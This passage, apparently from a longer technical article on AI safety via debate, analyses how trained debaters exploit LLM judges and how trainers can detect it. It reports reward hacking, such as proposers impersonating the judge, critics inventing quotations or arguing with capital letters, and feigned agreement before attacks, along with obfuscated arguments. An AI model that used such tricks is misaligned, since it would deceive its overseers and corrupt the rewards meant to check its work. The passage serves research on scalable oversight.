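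A rising reward cannot show whether the proposer is giving more correct answers or the judge is accepting more wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects), and estimates both from answers that people have also labelled. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and half of the answers correct, the judge accepts 60% of all answers. If this figure rises to 66% during training, the proposer may have improved from 50% to 60% correct. Just as possibly, the proposer's accuracy has not changed and the judge now rejects only 58% of wrong answers. Something similar to this second case happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model directly on a judge's rewards. In such a case, using the sensitivity and specificity measured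 before training would overestimate the proposer's accuracy, so the trainer has to estimate them again.

Rechecking requires new debates between the current debaters, on questions with known answers that neither the debaters nor the judge saw in training. The number of debates needed depends on their purpose. Sixteen labels were enough to improve a single temperature in Afrin and Shihab's experiments, but a reliability curve needs far more. With 50 debates in which the judge's confidence in the favoured side is near 0.70, the observed share in which that side is right has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Reducing the error to 2.5 points takes about 340 such debates. The two sides of one debate count as a single observation because their confidences add up to 1. Several rollouts from the same question also add much less information than new questions.

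The trainer should also draw separate curves for different kinds of debate, such as those with many quotations and those with few, and for easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues call a question easy if their debater, before training on the judge's verdicts, picks the right answer when free to choose. Their judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% of those on hard ones, so a single curve for all questions could hide overconfidence on the hard ones.

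If the judge's probabilities have drifted but its discrimination has not fallen, fitting a new temperature corrects the rewards. A trainer who reuses old preference pairs must then rescore them, which requires records of the confidence for every transcript, not just the averages. If discrimination has fallen, changing the temperature will not restore it, and the judge needs new training on the current debaters' transcripts.

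Between these checks, a second judge can give some warning that models are overfitting to the training judge, without needing any labels. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which took no part in training, judge their debaters and consultants at different stages of training. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned what persuaded the training judge in particular. A high correlation is weaker evidence that there is no overfitting, because two language models can share the same mistakes.

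## What training has achieved and how debaters exploit the judge

Training against a fixed judge has made models better at winning debates. In some experiments it has also made the judge more accurate, or improved the answers that models propose. The same training has taught models to impersonate the judge, invent errors and argue in capital letters.

### Stronger debaters and a slightly more accurate judge

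The 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues is the most direct test of dense rewards in debate. They saved copies of the model during training and had every copy debate every other on 433 questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about short stories. They used the results to give each copy an Elo rating, from which they calculated how often it would beat an average opponent. The model that had only learned to imitate earlier debates would win 31% of the time, and the fully trained model would win 67%. In direct matches, the trained model beat its starting point 82.5% of the time.

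The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the starting model did. The judge had never trained on these models' speeches, and the debaters were not rewarded for making it more accurate. The gain appeared on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, but with 433 questions a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points. The p-value presumably pools many results on the same questions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. They note that the only earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, found no significant gain in judge accuracy.

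Training a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent made the consultant more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from the judge hearing both sides. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge's accuracy was 68% with a single consultancy. Averaging its verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and putting both consultants' speeches into one transcript raised it to 75%, close to debate's 77%. Debate's lead over the combined transcript was 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 points on hard ones.

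Debaters and consultants also learned different quoting habits. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. Quotations are valuable in this setting because the software marks each one as genuine or false, so the judge can trust the genuine ones without seeing the story. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quoted words (a barely significant trend), even though the judge's instructions for consultancies said to trust only quotations. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. These habits may explain why GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with the training judge far more about debaters than about consultants.

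The debaters learned little about refutation. In one published debate, about why a family is travelling through space, each side opens its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, then returns to its own case.

### What the 2024 result leaves open

The experiments don't show whether any of these gains came from rewarding speeches separately, because Arnesen and colleagues did not train a debater on the same debates with one reward for the whole debate. They compared several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward, but every version used branching rollouts to score each speech.

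Rewarding each speech separately may have mattered little, since the judge was just as accurate in one-turn debates, where each side gives a single speech and there is no credit to divide among speeches. Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate model for these debates.

The one-turn format also isolates the effect of training with an opponent. Nobody can reply, so the judge sees the same kind of transcript whether the speeches come from two debaters or two consultants. Yet from halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and only the comparison with the final consultancy checkpoint was not significant. This is probably because an unsupported claim earns less reward when the judge sees it next to a well-quoted one, which discourages such claims even without rewards for individual speeches. Dense rewards are more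 useful when a debate is long and later speeches often change the verdict, which was not the case here.

### Training answers with and without a critic

In 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate improves the answers a model gives on its own. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition mathematics problems, and a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below this level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One comparison run used the true answers as the reward, while all the others used them only to measure the results.

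| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy stays near its peak |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge's rewards and training with true answers, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. This estimate comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

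The decline after the peak matters more in practice, because a trainer can find the peak only by checking accuracy against known answers. Without those answers, training would continue past the peak, and the model trained without a critic would end up well below 72.6%.

Without a critic, the model learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The model had to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. It answered 128, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. It then added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win" (Bob is the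 critic's name). The judge accepted the solution, but the correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive at any point while the secretary types the others.

The judge's behaviour changed too, although its weights were frozen. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, evidently because the solutions sounded as if they had already been checked.

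Other remedies did worse than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, but the model learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and steepened the decline. Debates that allowed a draw were no better than having no critic.

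### Tracking the judge's link to the truth

To measure exploitation, Kenton and colleagues treated the judge as a classifier that accepts or rejects each answer, and compared its verdicts with the truth. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

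MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. The same quantity can be written as

MCC = (s − f) √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

where s is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, f the share of wrong answers it accepts, p the share of answers that are correct, and q the share it accepts overall. The difference s − f, called the *acceptance gap* below, is the extra reward that a correct answer earns on average. If it falls to zero, the reward no longer favours correct answers.

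Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC. The MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one.

The MCC can also fall when the judge hasn't changed, because it depends on how many answers are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.35 when 65% of answers are correct and 0.34 when 75% are. But if the proposer improves until it is right 95% of the time, the MCC drops to 0.20. The acceptance gap is a safer measure for a proposer that is almost always right.

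### Why the critiques needed word limits

The stable results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In their post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues add that in preliminary runs without these limits, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When a critic wins regardless of what the proposer writes, s and f both approach zero. Correct and wrong solutions then earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn anything useful from it.

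In the main runs, the critic had to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, but it could first reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar across the three limits.

Some of the short critiques were very good. One problem asks for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer reduced it to a question about the roots of a cubic equation and evaluated the expression at a boundary value, which gave about 15.86. The critic pointed out that the cubic has only one real root at that boundary value, so no three positive numbers satisfy the conditions. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the proposer's answer that the judge might not have caught the error alone.

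Other critiques exploited the judge. The critic complained about harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. When the critic had 150 words, it turned to bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads by default to debaters exploiting the judge, unless the rules restrict them. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and if the restrictions keep the judge from seeing the explanation, it will accept the wrong answer.

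### Better proposals while the judge gets worse

Results were more mixed in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as the closest to their own. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Proposals became more accurate throughout training. With this judge, debate training produced better proposals than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on true answers.

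Meanwhile the judge's verdicts got worse, most clearly in a four-speech format in which the critic spoke twice and had the last word. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and turn against the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. When a copy of Qwen was the judge, the same pattern appeared more slowly and less severely.

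These results come from one random seed per setting. The experimenters had also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic, which may have favoured debate. The task was also easier than DeepMind's. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the experimenters capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work within the cap.

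### How both results can be right

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse because its training depends on the acceptance gap and not on the judge's accuracy. Suppose 80% of proposals are correct, and the critic learns an attack that lowers the judge's acceptance of all proposals by 50 points:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 90% | 40% |
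| Wrong proposals accepted | 60% | 10% |
| Acceptance gap | 30 points | 30 points |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The judge is now no more accurate than chance, but correct proposals still earn 0.3 more reward on average than wrong ones. Subtracting the average reward of sibling proposals removes the effect of the overall fall in acceptance, so the proposer continues to learn.

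Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. The critic then relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. In one run they also told both players to mislead the judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with this judge.

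The results of the two experiments thus differ mainly in how well the judge resisted exploitation. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge reasoned at length, the critiques were short, and the critic spoke only once, all of which would have helped. The problems were also harder, so the critic had more real errors to find. If 95% of proposals are correct, an honest critic can win at most 5% of debates, and any further wins have to come from false attacks. Llama 3.1 8B also seems to have deferred to the critic instead of checking its claims. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate doesn't help a judge that does this. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

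In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues the case regardless of the truth. But they also warn that rewarding a model for one kind of cheating may lead it to misbehave more broadly, and they train one set of weights for both roles. If half of a model's updates train it to persuade a judge that correct solutions are wrong, it could carry that habit elsewhere, which would not show up in their accuracy figures.

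### What more rollouts cannot correct

More rollouts average out luck in how a debate continues, but not the judge's own errors. Suppose a critic can make an honest objection, which leads to an average final confidence of 0.60 in its position, or a loud and empty attack, which leads to 0.75. A careful judge would have given the attack 0.30. If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the labels come out as follows:

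| Rollouts per speech | Share of labels that favour the empty attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 32 | 99.9% |

Averaging the judge's confidence over more rollouts reduces noise, but the average is still wrong if the judge is fooled, and the more consistent labels train the debater to keep fooling it. Averaging more judge votes has the same limitation. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge even though each reward averaged eight votes.

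New questions do not prevent debaters from exploiting the judge if the same trick works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on unseen problems when the reward came from a judge than when it came from true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. A high reward on held-out questions is therefore no evidence against exploitation.

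Rewards for single speeches might even teach some tricks faster. In the Qwen experiment, the critic's friendly first speech was useful only because it set up the attack in the critic's last speech. A reward based on the judge's immediate opinion would have penalised the first speech, whereas rollouts would count the effect of the later attack and so reinforce it directly.

### Length, emphasis and style

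Tests on ordinary text can make a judge look safer than it is. *Reliability without Validity (2026)* audited 21 model judges and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them on a standard benchmark of chatbot answers. But the audit measured the average effect of length in existing responses. Training can lead a critic to the particular kind of long text that persuades its judge, as happened in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

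The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges (2026)*, three judges, including a Llama and a Flash model, preferred padded responses, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A trainer therefore has to test the judge that will supply the rewards.

Debaters can manipulate human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about which suspect in a detective story was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early anchoring claim. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for length alone was 11.1 points but was not statistically significant. The researchers instructed models to use these techniques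 and kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six model judges. The study therefore shows that the techniques can work on people, but it doesn't measure how often training would produce them.

Only 30% of the participants identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Participants who based their explanation on physical evidence were right in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Asking judges to assess the evidence for each claim before they decide might therefore help, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. Telling judges to resist persuasion is not enough by itself. DeepMind's judge was told to ignore persuasive language, but the critic's bluffs still swayed the weakened version.

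### The last word

The closing speech is a weak point of any method based on rollouts, because no opponent can expose an error in it.

Early language model judges were strongly biased towards the last speaker. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation (2024)* found that GPT-3.5 significantly favoured the side that ended the debate. In *Debatrix (2024)*, GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last. The paper attributes this to the last speaker being able to refute the others without facing a reply, and so seeming more convincing.

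The people in the study by Liu and colleagues seemed to favour the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. A trainer should measure the effect of order for each judge by running the same cases in both orders.

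One remedy is to have both sides give their final speeches at the same time, as Arnesen and colleagues did, but then neither side can answer a false claim in the other's final speech. Another is to give the proposer a rebuttal. A rebuttal raised the accuracy of DeepMind's weakened judge nearly to that of the standard judge without a rebuttal. When Arcadia Alignment selected the best of several samples without training, extra rounds also reduced overfitting to the judge. But a rebuttal gives the proposer the last word, and DeepMind's proposer learned to use it to write in capital letters and accuse the critic.

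### Obfuscated arguments

In the failures described so far, a more careful reader could correct the judge. Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with, because neither the judge nor the opponent can find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how the problem emerged in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which almost every step was true. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

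Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is known to be composite but nobody has publicly factored. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors, picks some number X, and offers two claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above X. At least one claim must be false. But an opponent that could always tell which claim is false could find the factors by repeating the question with different values of X. The honest debater can only reply that there is an error somewhere.

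A dishonest debater can say the same about a long and valid proof. In both cases, one side says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains an error, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct, so the two look alike to the judge. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. But in their physics debates, they found no reliable way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

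Such an argument scores well in rollouts. Suppose it has 1,000 steps with one error, and the opponent has room to check ten of them. The opponent finds the error in 1% of rollouts. If the judge's final confidence is 0.10 when that happens and 0.80 otherwise, the argument's value is 0.793, almost the same as the 0.80 for a sound argument of the same length. A 95% chance of exposing the error at least once would take about 300 rollouts, and the average would still be close to 0.79. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computation to check so many steps, the debaters might as well write out the whole argument and have a model check every line.

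*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution in theory by changing the rules of debate. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each smaller claim, not find the error. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the RSA example, the estimator can give each of the two claims a probability of one half. The prover cannot locate the factors either, so it cannot show that either probability is wrong, and the false argument fails.

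Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. Many long arguments are unstable. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims, its probability is 37% when each claim has a probability of 0.99, but 5% when each has 0.97. The rules reject a correct argument of this kind unless the prover can find a more robust one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an incorrect definition of stability. The proof concerns idealised players, so it does not show whether training would lead language models to play this way.

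In the usual kind of debate, the danger probably grows with the debaters' ability. A stronger model writing a long proof or a large program has far more room for a thousand-step argument than eight-billion-parameter models arguing about a story in two short speeches.

### Warning signs and responses

A trainer can watch for most forms of exploitation during a run. Every response in the table has a drawback, so it makes sense to confirm a warning before acting on it.

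| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's confidence rises while accuracy on known answers falls | The proposer has learned to fool the judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add a critic or use a stronger judge | Labelled questions kept out of training, lost training time, and rescoring of old data if the judge changes |
| One role wins nearly every debate | The judge responds to the role or its tactics and not to the arguments | Limit that role's words, or change who speaks last | Less room for sound but complicated objections |
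| Speeches grow longer or more emphatic | Length or formatting raises the judge's confidence | Remove formatting before judging, and cap the length | Some errors take space to explain |
| Speeches contain remarks about the judge or the verdict | Such remarks lead the judge to check less | Penalise them, or remove them before judging | Blocks only tricks that the trainer already knows |
| The judge rejects more correct answers | The critic makes false attacks | Have the critic name one specific error, and check it with a separate tool | Works only where such a tool exists |
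| Gains vanish with a second judge | The debaters have adapted to one judge's weaknesses | Train with several judges, and keep another for testing | More computation, and errors that all the judges share remain |

The response to false attacks resembles the method of *RLAC (2025)*, which trains a critic to name one probable factual error in a text and has an external validator check it. In programming, the critic could supply an input on which the program supposedly fails, and running the program would show whether it does. Essays and research plans can rarely be tested this way.

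Small test sets can miss a real decline. With 400 answers, of which 70% are correct, the acceptance gap has a standard error of about five points, and the change in the gap between two checkpoints has a standard error of about seven. A fall from 30 points to 15 would be only about two standard errors, but with 1,600 answers it would be more than four. Recording the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately also helps, because a fall in both suggests a critic that attacks everything, while a rise in both suggests a proposer that fools the judge.

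A win rate near 100% is easier to notice, but it needs the same comparison, because a critic should win most debates if most proposals are wrong. It should win much less often against correct proposals than against wrong ones.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This judge has to read only a sample of debates, so it adds little compute to a run. But it can share weaknesses with the training judge, especially if both come from the same family of models, and an obfuscated argument could mislead both.
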